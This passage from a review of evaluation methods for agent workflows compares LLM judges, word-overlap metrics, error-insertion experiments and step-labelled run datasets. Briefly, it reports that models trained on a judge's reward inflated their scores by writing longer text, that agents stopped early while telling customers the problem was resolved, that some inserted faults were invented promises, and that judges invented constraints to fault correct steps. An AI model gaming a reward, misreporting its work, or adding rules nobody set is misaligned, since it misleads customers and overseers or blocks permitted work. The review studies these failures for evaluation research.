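*FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026) is a rare comparison of LLM judges with much simpler metrics. Its workflows are configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests software when developers change it. The steps are commands in these files, such as an instruction to install a package. The results may not carry over to agent workflows, because no LLM agent follows these steps or chooses between them in conversation with a customer.

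Five LLMs predicted the next command in each file. The researchers sampled 350 predictions that differed from the developer's command, because a different command can still do the same job. For example, "pip install" and "pip3 install" may have the same effect on a given machine. Two authors labelled each prediction as correct, almost correct (it needs a minor change) or incorrect. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82. They settled most disagreements by discussion, and a third author decided the remaining 18.

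The same five LLMs then served as judges, with and without an example in the prompt. The researchers also calculated BLEU, which counts short word sequences that two texts share, and ROUGE, which here measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both.

| Scorer | Alpha with the final human labels | Spearman correlation with them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, no example | 0.701 | 0.703 |
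| GPT-4.1, one example | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, one example | 0.285 | 0.382 |
| ROUGE | Not applicable | 0.692 |
| BLEU | Not applicable | 0.514 |

The best judge's correlation with human ratings was only 0.011 higher than ROUGE's, which is well within sampling error for 350 commands. That judge was also the best of ten combinations of model and prompt on the same data, so its lead is probably a little inflated. These correlations provide little support for Huang and colleagues' argument that LLM judges capture the purpose of a command in a way that word overlap cannot, though the argument may be true.

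ROUGE may do well here because two commands that do the same job usually share most of their text. Candidate B, which describes the refund workflow in different words, would be much harder to score correctly with ROUGE.

The sample also contained no exact matches. Including them would probably have raised the correlations for both ROUGE and a competent judge, since each would have scored them correctly.

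The gap between the best judge's alpha of 0.701 and the human alpha of 0.82 probably understates how far the judge falls short. The human alpha measures agreement between two people before they discussed their labels, while the judge's alpha measures its agreement with the labels they settled on afterwards, which should contain fewer mistakes. Most of the judges' errors were on commands that people had labelled "almost correct". The Claude models and GPT-4.1 also tended to be strict, labelling correct commands "almost correct".

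### Looking only for failures that prevent the goal

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) ignores small differences and uses an LLM judge to check whether a plan contains a critical failure. This is an error serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal or to make the plan unusable, such as a missing step, a contradiction or severe vagueness. The judge sees a reference but is told to accept other valid methods. A plan with any critical failure fails, and a model's score is the share of its plans that pass.

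Under this rule, Candidate A should fail and the reworded Candidate B should pass.

In pilot studies, annotators found the rule hard to apply. Some marked every difference from the reference as critical, while others missed obvious failures in fluent text, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.273. The researchers then improved the training, added examples, and chose the three people who did best on a qualification test. These three labelled 200 plans with an alpha of 0.593. Part of the improvement may come from selecting annotators who already interpreted the rule as the researchers did.

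The same people, judging the same plans, agreed moderately well on whether a plan would work but much less on where it first went wrong, with an alpha of 0.307. This finding is especially relevant to scoring individual steps. An error can be hard to assign to a step when, for instance, the plan leaves something out.

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, apply the same rule to plans for tasks from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. They call their judge StepEval. It is an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on 82,000 of GPT-5's judgements to make scoring cheaper. Both teams compared GPT-5 and their smaller judge with the majority verdict of three annotators on 200 plans:

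| | How2Everything | StepBench |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between annotators | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5 matches the majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Small judge matches the majority | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| An annotator matches the other two | 84.7–88.5% | 87.2–90.5% |

The annotators appear to do slightly better than GPT-5 in both studies, but in *StepBench* the last row leaves out every plan on which the other two annotators disagreed. Those are probably the hardest plans, and GPT-5 judged them too.

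A rough calculation gives a fairer comparison. About half of the plans failed, so if the three annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, an alpha of 0.612 implies that each is right about 89 per cent of the time. A fourth annotator of the same skill would match the majority on about 86.5 per cent of all 200 plans. GPT-5 is therefore about as good as one more annotator, and StepEval is a little worse. Under the same assumptions, the expected figure for the last row of the table is 88 per cent, which is within the range that Rahmani and colleagues report.

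The judge and the annotators could still share mistakes, because both relied on the same references. The judge's prompt describes the reference as certain to achieve the goal. But when annotators checked 200 of the benchmark's references, a majority considered only 81.5 per cent correctly edited, with the necessary steps kept and in a logical order. The judge's test used the same 200 references. If a reference omits an essential step, the annotators and the judge may both approve a plan that also omits it.

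A judge that agrees with humans on ordinary plans also may not remain reliable once developers train models to score well with it. Chang and colleagues used their judge's verdicts as a training reward. When they did not control length, the models learned to write instructions 34 to 53 per cent longer than the references, and their scores rose by suspiciously large amounts.

Critical-failure judging suits instructions with a single path better than workflows with many branches. If the goal is to serve every customer, a workflow that blocks all of them and one that blocks only a few both fail, and the judge cannot rank them. A developer could ask the judge for a verdict on each path, which would make the method similar to simulation without the conversation.

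### When a different order is a failure

StepEval's instructions allow steps in a different order if this does not affect the outcome. The prompt also gives an example where order matters, in which a chemistry procedure adds a drying agent before heating the mixture, whereas the reference adds it at the end.

*StepBench* also has a stricter test, in which models must put shuffled steps back into exactly the reference order. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 63.0 per cent of procedures correct. Its accuracy fell from 86.8 per cent for procedures with two steps to 33.1 per cent for those with nine or more. A score based on edit distance, which gives partial credit, fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Rahmani's team point out that a different order can still be a valid plan, because some steps can be swapped. Long procedures usually have more such steps, so exact matching may understate a model's ability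 most on long workflows.

Even so, the models that did best at restoring the order also tended to write the most plans that StepEval judged valid, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 across 14 model configurations. This correlation does not involve human ratings, and there were large exceptions. Two versions of Qwen3 4B restored the exact order for 38.0 and 35.2 per cent of procedures, but StepEval passed 11.2 per cent of the first model's plans and 57.3 per cent of the second's.

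### What the different designs leave open

| Study | What people did | Items | Main result | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquez Ayala and colleagues | Rated how well a workflow met a request | 30 | Pearson 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.89 |
| *DRFLOW* | Matched predicted steps to reference steps | 20 | Pearson 0.883 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| Huang and colleagues | Labelled whether a command did the same job | 350 | Spearman 0.703 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
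| Chang and colleagues | Looked for critical failures | 200 | 83.0% agreement | 77% to 88% |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Looked for critical failures | 200 | 85.5% agreement | 80% to 90% |

The two studies with the highest correlations have the fewest items. Their intervals overlap with each other and with those for most of Choubey and colleagues' metrics, so the order could easily change if the studies were repeated with new workflows. More items would narrow the intervals, but the correlations and agreement rates would still be on different scales.

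Testing a single metric also makes its result hard to judge, because there is nothing to compare it with. In *FLOWSTEP*, the best judge's correlation of 0.703 looks much less impressive next to ROUGE, which takes very little compute, than it would on its own. *DRFLOW* and the FlowSim study have no such baseline, so a much cruder score might have done nearly as well on their workflows. None of these studies compares embedding similarity or a question-answer check with human ratings, so they cannot confirm or overturn the top and bottom places in Choubey and colleagues' ranking.

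The human tasks also use different criteria. The refund workflow discussed earlier is correct except for its last step, which closes the customer's account. Under the same assumptions as before, FlowSim would give it 0.96 because only one of its nodes is superfluous. Step matching would give it an F1 score of 0.91, with perfect recall and one unmatched step out of six. An annotator looking for critical failures would probably reject it.

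## Experiments that insert known errors into workflows

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers test metrics without them. They take a workflow that they consider correct, damage it in a known way, and check whether the metric's score falls. *WorkflowPerturb*, by Madhav Kanda and colleagues, does this on a large scale.

The idea came from a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling computer incidents. Engineers approve each workflow, but a new language model or a changed prompt can produce a different one, and someone has to decide whether the new version is safe to use. If a metric drops from 0.90 to 0.84, the new version may have lost an essential step or only use different words.

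### Removing, merging and rewording steps

Kanda and colleagues took 4,973 reference workflows from an existing benchmark, mostly how-to guides and simulated household tasks. The median workflow has six steps. They made nine altered versions of each workflow by removing, merging or rewording 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its steps, for a total of 44,757 altered versions.

These percentages are approximate for short workflows because the researchers rounded up the number of steps. In a six-step workflow, "10 per cent" means one step (17 per cent), "30 per cent" means two (33 per cent) and "50 per cent" means three.

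GPT-4o made the alterations, and a program checked that it had changed the right number of steps. Its first attempts failed this check for 18 per cent of the removals, 28 per cent of the merges and 45 per cent of the rewordings. The researchers sent the failures back with an error message and then tried other models. About 200 difficult cases remained, which they had to repair separately.

The researchers read 90 altered workflows, 30 of each kind, because counting steps cannot show whether a merged step kept its content or a reworded one kept its meaning. They found one failure, a merged workflow that kept the instruction to print a shipping label but omitted the instruction to send the package. This result is reassuring, but the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, and all 90 workflows came from wikiHow articles.

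### The metrics in the experiment

The experiment includes one of the five kinds of metric described earlier, a Likert-scale grader, for which GPT-4o gives scores from 0 to 5. The other six metrics compare wording, meaning, structure or order.

BLEU and GLEU compare wording, treating each workflow as one continuous text. BLEU, which Huang and colleagues also used, counts shared word sequences and penalises predictions that are too short. GLEU also measures how many of the reference's sequences appear in the prediction.

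BERTScore compares the meaning of two texts. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and BERTScore calculates precision, recall and F1 from the cosine similarities between these vectors. Kanda and colleagues applied it to pairs of steps, comparing the first predicted step with the first reference step, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter workflow ended.

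Chain F1 and Graph F1 compare structure. Both begin by matching predicted steps to reference steps one to one, using embeddings, and discard any match with a cosine similarity below 0.8. Chain F1 then finds the longest series of matched steps that follows the reference order:

Chain F1 = 2 × steps in the series ÷ (predicted steps + reference steps)

Graph F1 uses the same formula but counts the steps in the largest part of the workflow that has the same connections in both versions. The researchers used a faster approximation. If the refund workflow loses its last step, both metrics are 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. If it loses step 2, the shipping check, Chain F1 is still 0.89, but Graph F1 falls to 0.67 because step 1 now leads directly to steps 3 and 4, and only steps 3, 4 and 5 keep their original connections.

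Kendall's tau compares order. It looks at every pair of matched steps:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two neighbouring steps in a five-step workflow reverses one of the ten pairs of steps, so tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8.

### How the scores changed

The table gives the average scores after alterations of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. The judge grades on a scale from 0 to 1.

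| Metric | Steps removed | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.44 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.85 |
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| GLEU | 0.80, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.86, 0.70, 0.53 | 0.86, 0.67, 0.52 |
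| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
| LLM judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

Kanda and colleagues summarise each trio of scores as a sensitivity:

sensitivity = 2.5 × (average score at 10 per cent − average score at 50 per cent)

For Kendall's tau and merged steps, the sensitivity is 2.5 × (0.74 − 0.17), or about 1.42. The factor of 2.5 comes from dividing by 0.4, the difference between the two levels of alteration, so a sensitivity of 1 means that the score falls by 0.1 for every additional 10 per cent of steps altered.

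BERTScore has the lowest sensitivity to removed steps (0.24) and merged steps (0.23). The figure for merged steps is misleading because the formula ignores any fall in score before the 10 per cent level. An unaltered workflow scores 1, and the mildest merges had already cut BERTScore by 0.59, which left little room for it to fall further.

Chain F1 and Graph F1 fall steadily as more steps are removed, largely because of how they are calculated. If all the remaining steps match, a six-step workflow that loses one, two or three steps has a Chain F1 of 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67, and the reported averages are close to these values. The result confirms that the metric reflects the number of missing steps, but not that it penalizes the loss of an essential step more than the loss of a trivial one.

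Removing steps should leave Kendall's tau at 1, since the remaining steps are still in order. But the reported averages are close to the share of steps left after one, two or three are removed, which is 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50 for a six-step workflow and 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 for a five-step one. The program probably also penalised missing steps, so these figures show little about how well tau detects a wrong order.

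### Why BERTScore rises when more steps are missing

BERTScore falls from 0.81 to 0.68 when the share of missing steps increases from 10 to 30 per cent, but it rises to 0.72 at 50 per cent because of how the researchers paired the steps.

Suppose the refund workflow is missing step 2. BERTScore then compares its steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, in order, with reference steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, so only the first pair contains the same step. If the workflow is missing steps 4 and 5 instead, BERTScore compares steps 1, 2 and 3 with themselves and gives a perfect score, although the workflow no longer covers customers whose items have shipped.

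Removing more steps also leaves fewer pairs to compare, with the average falling from 5.5 to 4.1 and then to 3.0. The remaining pairs come from the start of the workflow, where fewer steps have moved out of place. At the 50 per cent level, workflows with one or two pairs averaged 0.78, while workflows with six or more averaged 0.58.

The prompt's worked example of a removal deletes the last step, and GPT-4o may have copied this, which may have contributed to the high scores. That could explain why BERTScore is 0.81 after a mild removal but 0.41 after a mild merge, although both can shift the positions of later steps. It would also explain why Graph F1 is no lower than Chain F1 for removals, since deleting a middle step should usually reduce Graph F1 more than Chain F1.

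A better way of pairing steps would avoid much of this problem, so the experiment is weak evidence against comparing the meanings of individual steps.

### Where the LLM judge stops distinguishing

The judge's average grade drops sharply with the first missing step and hardly at all with later ones. It falls from 0.64 to 0.36 (1.8 out of 5 on the original scale) between the first two levels, and then only to 0.32 (1.6 out of 5).

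The grading instructions probably explain much of this. A workflow that "omits several key steps" should get a 2, whether it is missing two of its six steps or three. A scale with more detail at the lower end might separate these cases, but an engineer who only needs to know whether to reject the workflow may not care about the difference.

The judge did much better on rewording, where its average never fell below 0.98. Of the other metrics, only Kendall's tau was as stable. BLEU scores did not distinguish harmless rewording from missing content. They fell to 0.50 when half the steps were reworded and to 0.52 when 30 per cent were removed.

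Rewording also lowered the structural scores, although the steps and their connections had not changed. Graph F1 fell below 1 for 20 per cent of the workflows at the mildest level of rewording and 59 per cent at the most severe, and one workflow scored 0.27. The program treats a reworded step as missing when its similarity to the original falls below 0.8. A structural metric that matches free-text steps by their embeddings therefore has some of the same weaknesses as the embeddings.

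### Alert thresholds and their errors

Kanda and colleagues recommend a different alert for each type of change. The table shows how often each one went off.

| Alteration | Alert for missing steps (Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75) | Alert for merged steps (Kendall's tau below 0.65) | Alert for reworded steps (BLEU or GLEU below 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps removed | 2.9% | 4.3% | 13.5% |
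| 30% of steps removed | 58.4% | 70.5% | 92.2% |
| 50% of steps removed | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 10% of steps merged | 15.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| 30% of steps merged | 77.9% | 89.7% | 40.5% |
| 50% of steps merged | 99.9% | 100% | 83.0% |
| 10% of steps reworded | 1.6% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 30% of steps reworded | 9.8% | 1.4% | 58.8% |
| 50% of steps reworded | 21.5% | 1.7% | 91.8% |

The alert for missing steps misses 41.6 per cent of the workflows that have lost 30 per cent of their steps. Its threshold, a Chain F1 of 0.75, is almost the same as the average score at that level, so many of these workflows score too high to trigger it. For instance, if the remaining steps match, a six-step workflow that loses two steps scores 0.80 and passes, while a seven-step workflow that loses three scores 0.73 and triggers the alert.

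False alarms are also common. The alert for merged steps goes off for 21.0 per cent of the mildest merges, which the researchers meant it to let through. The alert for missing steps goes off for 21.5 per cent of workflows in which half the steps are harmlessly reworded.

Suppose that, of 100 updated workflows, 90 have only these harmless rewordings and ten have lost 30 per cent of their steps. The alert for missing steps would go off about 25 times, and about 19 of those would be false alarms. It would also fail to flag about four of the ten damaged workflows.

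On these figures, the alert based on Kendall's tau is also the better choice for missing steps. It detects 70.5 per cent of cases in which 30 per cent of the steps were removed, and rewording rarely triggers it. The BLEU alert detects changes in the text but is of limited use for judging whether they matter.

Kanda and colleagues describe the thresholds as starting points and suggest adjusting them to each company's workflows. They also suggest raising an alarm only when two metrics agree, or running cheap metrics first and using the LLM judge, which costs about half a cent to one cent per call, only for doubtful cases.

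### Why sensitivity is not agreement with people

Nobody rated how serious the alterations were. The experiment uses the share of altered steps to stand in for severity, so it measures how sensitive a metric is to known changes, not whether it agrees with human judges.

When an experiment bases the ideal score on the share of steps removed, that score can differ considerably from human judgment, because some steps matter more than others. Removing either step 1 or step 5 from a five-step refund workflow deletes 20 per cent of its steps, so an ideal metric under this design would give both versions the same score. An annotator would probably mark the loss of step 1 more harshly.

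The treatment of merged steps is also debatable. Kanda and colleagues assume that each step should correspond to one tool call, so they want the score to fall to 0.5 when half of a workflow's steps are merged. Choubey and colleagues see merging mainly as a matter of efficiency. An annotator who shares that view would consider high sensitivity to merges a fault in a metric, and would count any alert for a merge that keeps all the content as a false alarm.

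The experiment leaves out added or duplicated steps, wrong step order, wrong dependencies between steps and the wrong choice of tool, all of which are important kinds of error. None of the 44,757 altered versions therefore contains an error like the one in Candidate A, the refund workflow with swapped conditions. Long workflows are also scarce, since only 22 of the references have 16 or more steps.

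### Missing and shuffled steps in generated plans

Tabassum, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a metric called T-PlanScore in *MMPlanner*. An LLM reads a goal and a plan, without a reference, and gives a score from 0 to 100. To test the metric, they took plans their own system had written for recipes and wikiHow tasks, and shuffled the steps, deleted half of them, or did both. The table shows the results for recipes with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

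| Plan | T-PlanScore | Embedding similarity to a reference | METEOR (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.05 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Steps shuffled | 78.60 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Half the steps deleted | 78.12 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Both | 77.50 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

Embedding similarity barely changed when half the plan was removed and did not change at all when the steps were out of order. This fits its weak correlation of 0.412 with human scores in Choubey and colleagues' study. The embedding may mostly capture which dish the plan is for, and that stays the same when half the steps are missing.

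Tabassum and colleagues conclude that T-PlanScore detects damage that standard metrics miss. This is true when steps are shuffled but doubtful when they are deleted, because deletion lowered METEOR by 40 per cent and T-PlanScore by only 5 per cent.

T-PlanScore fell consistently as the researchers deleted more steps, but not by much. With 80 per cent of the steps gone, recipes still scored 75.02 on average, although the judge's instructions assign 60 to a plan that omits some important steps and 20 to one that fails completely. A pass mark of 70 would therefore let through many recipes too incomplete to cook from. Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that badly damaged plans sometimes get high scores. They inserted errors partly because human ratings of plan accuracy would have been expensive, so they do not report how well T-PlanScore agrees with people. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and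 a current one might give much lower scores.

Finding the wrong step in a plan is harder than noticing that the plan has got worse. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step in each wikiHow procedure with a step from another procedure in the same category, then asked models to find it without a reference workflow. Gemini 3 Flash did best, finding 71.1 per cent of the replacements, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 66.5 per cent. The models were told that exactly one step was wrong, which a judge would not normally be told. But the task would probably be much easier with a reference workflow.

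The effect of procedure length differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 68.5 per cent on procedures with four steps to 80.3 per cent on those with nine or more, perhaps because the extra steps made the one that didn't fit easier to spot. The accuracy of Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 51.1 per cent with three steps to 42.5 per cent with seven or eight.

### Errors inserted into runs

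Researchers have also inserted errors into runs, including some kinds that *WorkflowPerturb* lacks. Mohammadi took correct runs from the simulated support desk and added one of six faults to each, producing 50 faulty runs per fault. The agent used the wrong tool, invented a product code, skipped the eligibility check, refunded the wrong amount, stopped early or made an unsupported promise to the customer.

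The first four faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge running on Qwen2.5-14B, given only the customer's request and this reply, flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the correct runs just as often. The judge could not have detected the faults, because it received exactly the same text for both.

Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

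paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The result for these four faults is zero. A smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was given every step and flagged 99 per cent of all the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs, so reporting only the first figure would be misleading.

When Mohammadi showed the 14B judge every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with the first four faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction mattered as well as the extra information: in a later test, when the same model saw all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. The model still missed most of the runs in which the agent used the wrong tool.

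Even the step-by-step judge rarely detected an invented promise. It detected the false voucher offer all eight times, but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. If the test had used only the voucher, the judge would have seemed perfect, so results for one kind of error can depend heavily on the examples the researcher chooses.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, inserted unnecessary steps, which step accuracy ignores. They compared an ordinary LLM judge with one that also kept a structured list of each tool call, its input and its result. With the list, GPT-4.1's accuracy in labelling steps as necessary or unnecessary rose from 81.5 to 94.2 per cent. On a second dataset, where the judge was scored as correct on a run only if it found the exact number of unnecessary steps, the gain was just 1.8 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with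 the list.

Conditions seem particularly hard for models to judge. *CompliBench* (2026) inserts violations of company guidelines into conversations and records which turn contains each one. Even leading models were only modestly accurate. They penalised turns that followed the guidelines and missed real violations, mainly because they misjudged which situations a guideline covered. A judge with this weakness could easily overlook the swapped conditions in Candidate A.

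Inserted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 tasks, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs, all of them early stops. The checker could not detect wrong tools or invented promises. The step-by-step judge flagged six of these 13 runs, but 44 of the 50 inserted early stops. In the inserted early stops, the agent always ended by telling the customer that it was still looking into the request. In the seven natural cases that the judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order but wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved.

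## Datasets with human labels on every step of an agent's run

There is often no record of the steps an agent should have taken, for example when handling a refund. Embedding similarity, edit distance, step accuracy and question-answer checks then have nothing to compare the run with, so developers usually have an LLM judge read the record of the run. This resembles Likert-scale grading, except that the judge labels each step separately.

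Testing an automatic judge requires people to label the same steps, which is slow. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) spent about two hours labelling and checking each run in *TRAIL*. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* took 5 to 20 hours per task.

### Three labels and a rule about inherited mistakes

*AgentProcessBench*, published in March 2026, contains 1,000 runs with 8,509 labelled steps. Five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted the same 200 tasks. Fifty tasks come from each of four existing benchmarks, which cover web research, function calls, customer-service conversations and questions that need several facts from Wikipedia.

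Annotators label each step as correct, neutral (reasonable, but achieving little) or harmful. Repeating a failed call unchanged usually counts as harmful. So does any step that depends on an uncorrected mistake, under the dataset's error-propagation rule.

The run with the mistyped order ID shows how the rule works if the agent eventually notices its mistake. The item has not shipped, and after step 4 the customer objects that it never arrived.

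| Step | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for the order ID | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Looks up the wrong order, which has shipped | Harmful | Harmful |
| 3. Asks for the membership level | Harmful | Correct |
| 4. Approves a return | Harmful | Correct |
| 5. Admits the mistake and looks up the right order | Correct | Correct |
| 6. Issues the refund | Correct | Correct |
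| Share of correct steps | 50% | 83% |

The rule also changes judges' scores. A judge that overlooks the mistake and labels all six steps correct has a StepAcc of 83 per cent without the rule and 50 per cent with it, because the one oversight then makes three labels wrong. A judge that spots the mistake but assesses every step in isolation drops from 100 to 67 per cent.

Fan and colleagues therefore also report first-error accuracy, the share of runs in which the judge's first harmful label falls on the same step as the annotators'. A run also counts as a match if neither the judge nor the annotators label any step harmful. The propagation rule cannot affect this measure because it only changes labels after the first mistake. In the example, first-error accuracy counts the judge that spots the mistake as right and the judge that overlooks it as wrong under either rule.

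### How 20 judges compared with the annotators

Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges, counting a model with and without extended reasoning ("thinking") as separate judges. The table shows some of them. The last row is an estimate based on the published share of each label in the dataset.

| Judge | StepAcc | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
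| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Labelling every step correct | About 63% | Not known |

Eight of the 20 judges had a lower StepAcc than they would have had by labelling every step as correct. On the function-calling tasks, where about 77 per cent of steps are correct, only three judges beat this baseline. The best judge's 81.6 per cent is more impressive on the research tasks, where most steps are not correct, than on the function-calling tasks.

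First-error accuracy was lower than StepAcc for nearly every judge. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the root of a chain of errors is harder to find than its consequences. Another, simpler reason is that finding the first error takes several correct decisions in a row. To place it at step 5, a judge has to avoid a false alarm on the first four steps and then recognise the fifth as harmful. If it makes each decision correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently, it will succeed in only 59 per cent of runs. Longer runs should therefore reduce first-error accuracy more than StepAcc. On the longest quarter of runs, first-error accuracy did fall more, by 11 to 22 points depending on the judge, compared with 4 to 13 points for StepAcc.

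StepAcc and first-error accuracy correlate at 0.90 across judges, but they can rank a pair of judges differently. Gemini without thinking is well ahead of DeepSeek with thinking on StepAcc but behind it on first-error accuracy. On function calls, Gemini's StepAcc is 77.6 per cent, but it finds the first error in 40.8 per cent of runs. A developer who wants to know where to start repairing an agent would be better off with DeepSeek.

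### Too many positive labels

Fan and colleagues looked at the mistakes of the best commercial judge and the best open one, Qwen3-30B. Both labelled too many steps correct, and Qwen3-30B did so more often. A developer who used either judge to estimate the share of correct steps would probably get too high a figure.

The errors that judges missed were typically small factual mistakes in long texts, subtle misuse of a tool, and failed actions that the agent repeated without changing its approach. Judges also sometimes invented a constraint that was not in the task and marked a correct step as breaking it.

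Neutral steps were the hardest for both judges, which often labelled them correct. The value of an exploratory step may only become clear later, for instance when the agent uses what it found, but a judge has to assess the step without knowing that. Only about 5 per cent of steps are neutral, however. Even if the best judge had mislabelled them all, they would account for about five of the 18 percentage points it lost, so most of its errors must be on steps that people labelled correct or harmful.

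Some of the disagreement may come from conventions that a judge can learn. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs, rewarding it for matching the human labels. Its StepAcc on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent. Because those runs came from the same dataset, the result doesn't show whether the model got better at finding errors or learned how these annotators chose between labels.

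### Is the human limit 89 or 84 per cent?

Two people independently labelled every run and agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They then discussed their disagreements to produce the final labels. If chance agreement is the same for the best judge as for the annotators, the judge's 81.6 per cent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.61, which appears to be clearly lower than the annotators' kappa.

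Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and the labels of three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because pilot studies had shown that people found the web research and customer-service runs ambiguous. They told annotators to check each step for themselves, but two people who see the same suggestions may still accept the same wrong one, and this would count as agreement.

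To test for bias, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06 per cent of steps. The researchers consider this close enough to 89.1 per cent to suggest that the aids mainly made the work easier and introduced little bias.

I'd be wrong to subtract one figure from the other, though, because they measure different things.

 

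The 89.1 per cent figure is the agreement between two individuals, both with aids, before any discussion. The 84.06 per cent figure is the agreement between people without aids and labels that two others had already discussed. Discussion should remove mistakes, so people of the same skill should match the final labels more often than two individuals match each other. If the original annotators were equally accurate, made independent mistakes and always settled their disagreements correctly, each was right on about 94 per cent of steps, and a new group of the same skill would match the final labels about as often. On these assumptions, the people without aids fell about ten points short of that level, which is twice the five-point gap between the two reported figures.

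There are at least three possible reasons for this. People may miss more errors without help, the aids may have pulled the original annotators towards the models' mistakes, or the new group may have read the rules differently. Fan and colleagues point out that the final labels match each of the three models on only 66.9 to 72.1 per cent of steps, which shows that annotators often overruled the models, but not how often they would have agreed with them without seeing the models' labels. A more direct test would check whether, on the steps where the two groups disagree, the original labels match the models' labels more often than the new ones do.

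The 84 per cent figure is the fairer human comparison for an LLM judge working without aids, because the people also had no model labels and were scored against the final labels in the same way. The best judge is only about 2.5 points behind them. The human figure comes from 100 runs, or roughly 850 steps, so its margin of error is at least 2.5 points in either direction, and more because mistakes cluster within runs. On StepAcc, the best judge may therefore be about as good as an unaided person.

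A judge could exceed either figure, since it can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. It could also exceed 84 per cent by repeating mistakes that the aids introduced. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 supplied aids and also served as judges, but neither came first, so there is little sign that repeating these mistakes decided the ranking.

There is no human figure for first-error accuracy, so the dataset cannot show how far 65.8 per cent is from what people achieve.

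### Why weak agents can have a high share of correct steps

Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, yet its share of correct steps was relatively high. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, which left fewer steps over which mistakes could accumulate.

An agent that gets further before failing can have a lower share of correct steps. Suppose a weak agent takes two correct steps, draws a wrong conclusion and stops. Two of its three steps are correct (67 per cent). A stronger agent takes five correct steps, makes a mistake and then takes six more steps that depend on the mistake. It also fails, and five of its 12 steps are correct (42 per cent). The propagation rule widens the gap, because without it some of the last six steps might count as correct.

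Counting the correct steps before the first mistake would rank the two agents correctly, with two for the weak agent and five for the strong one. Success rates are also needed because failed runs can contain many correct steps. In the function-calling tasks, 64.3 per cent of the steps in failed runs were correct.

### Longer runs and newer judges

The runs in *AgentProcessBench* average fewer than nine steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) releases the Traverse dataset, which has 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps from software engineering, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Some of these runs have 200 steps.

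Traverse labels a step wrong only if the agent commits to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had and that leads away from any path to a solution, so a mistake does not automatically make later steps wrong. Wrong steps still come in clusters. In the software runs, 40.4 per cent of the steps after a wrong step were wrong, compared with 3.0 per cent of those after a correct one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 per cent. The clusters in *AgentProcessBench* are therefore probably not just a product of its labelling rule.

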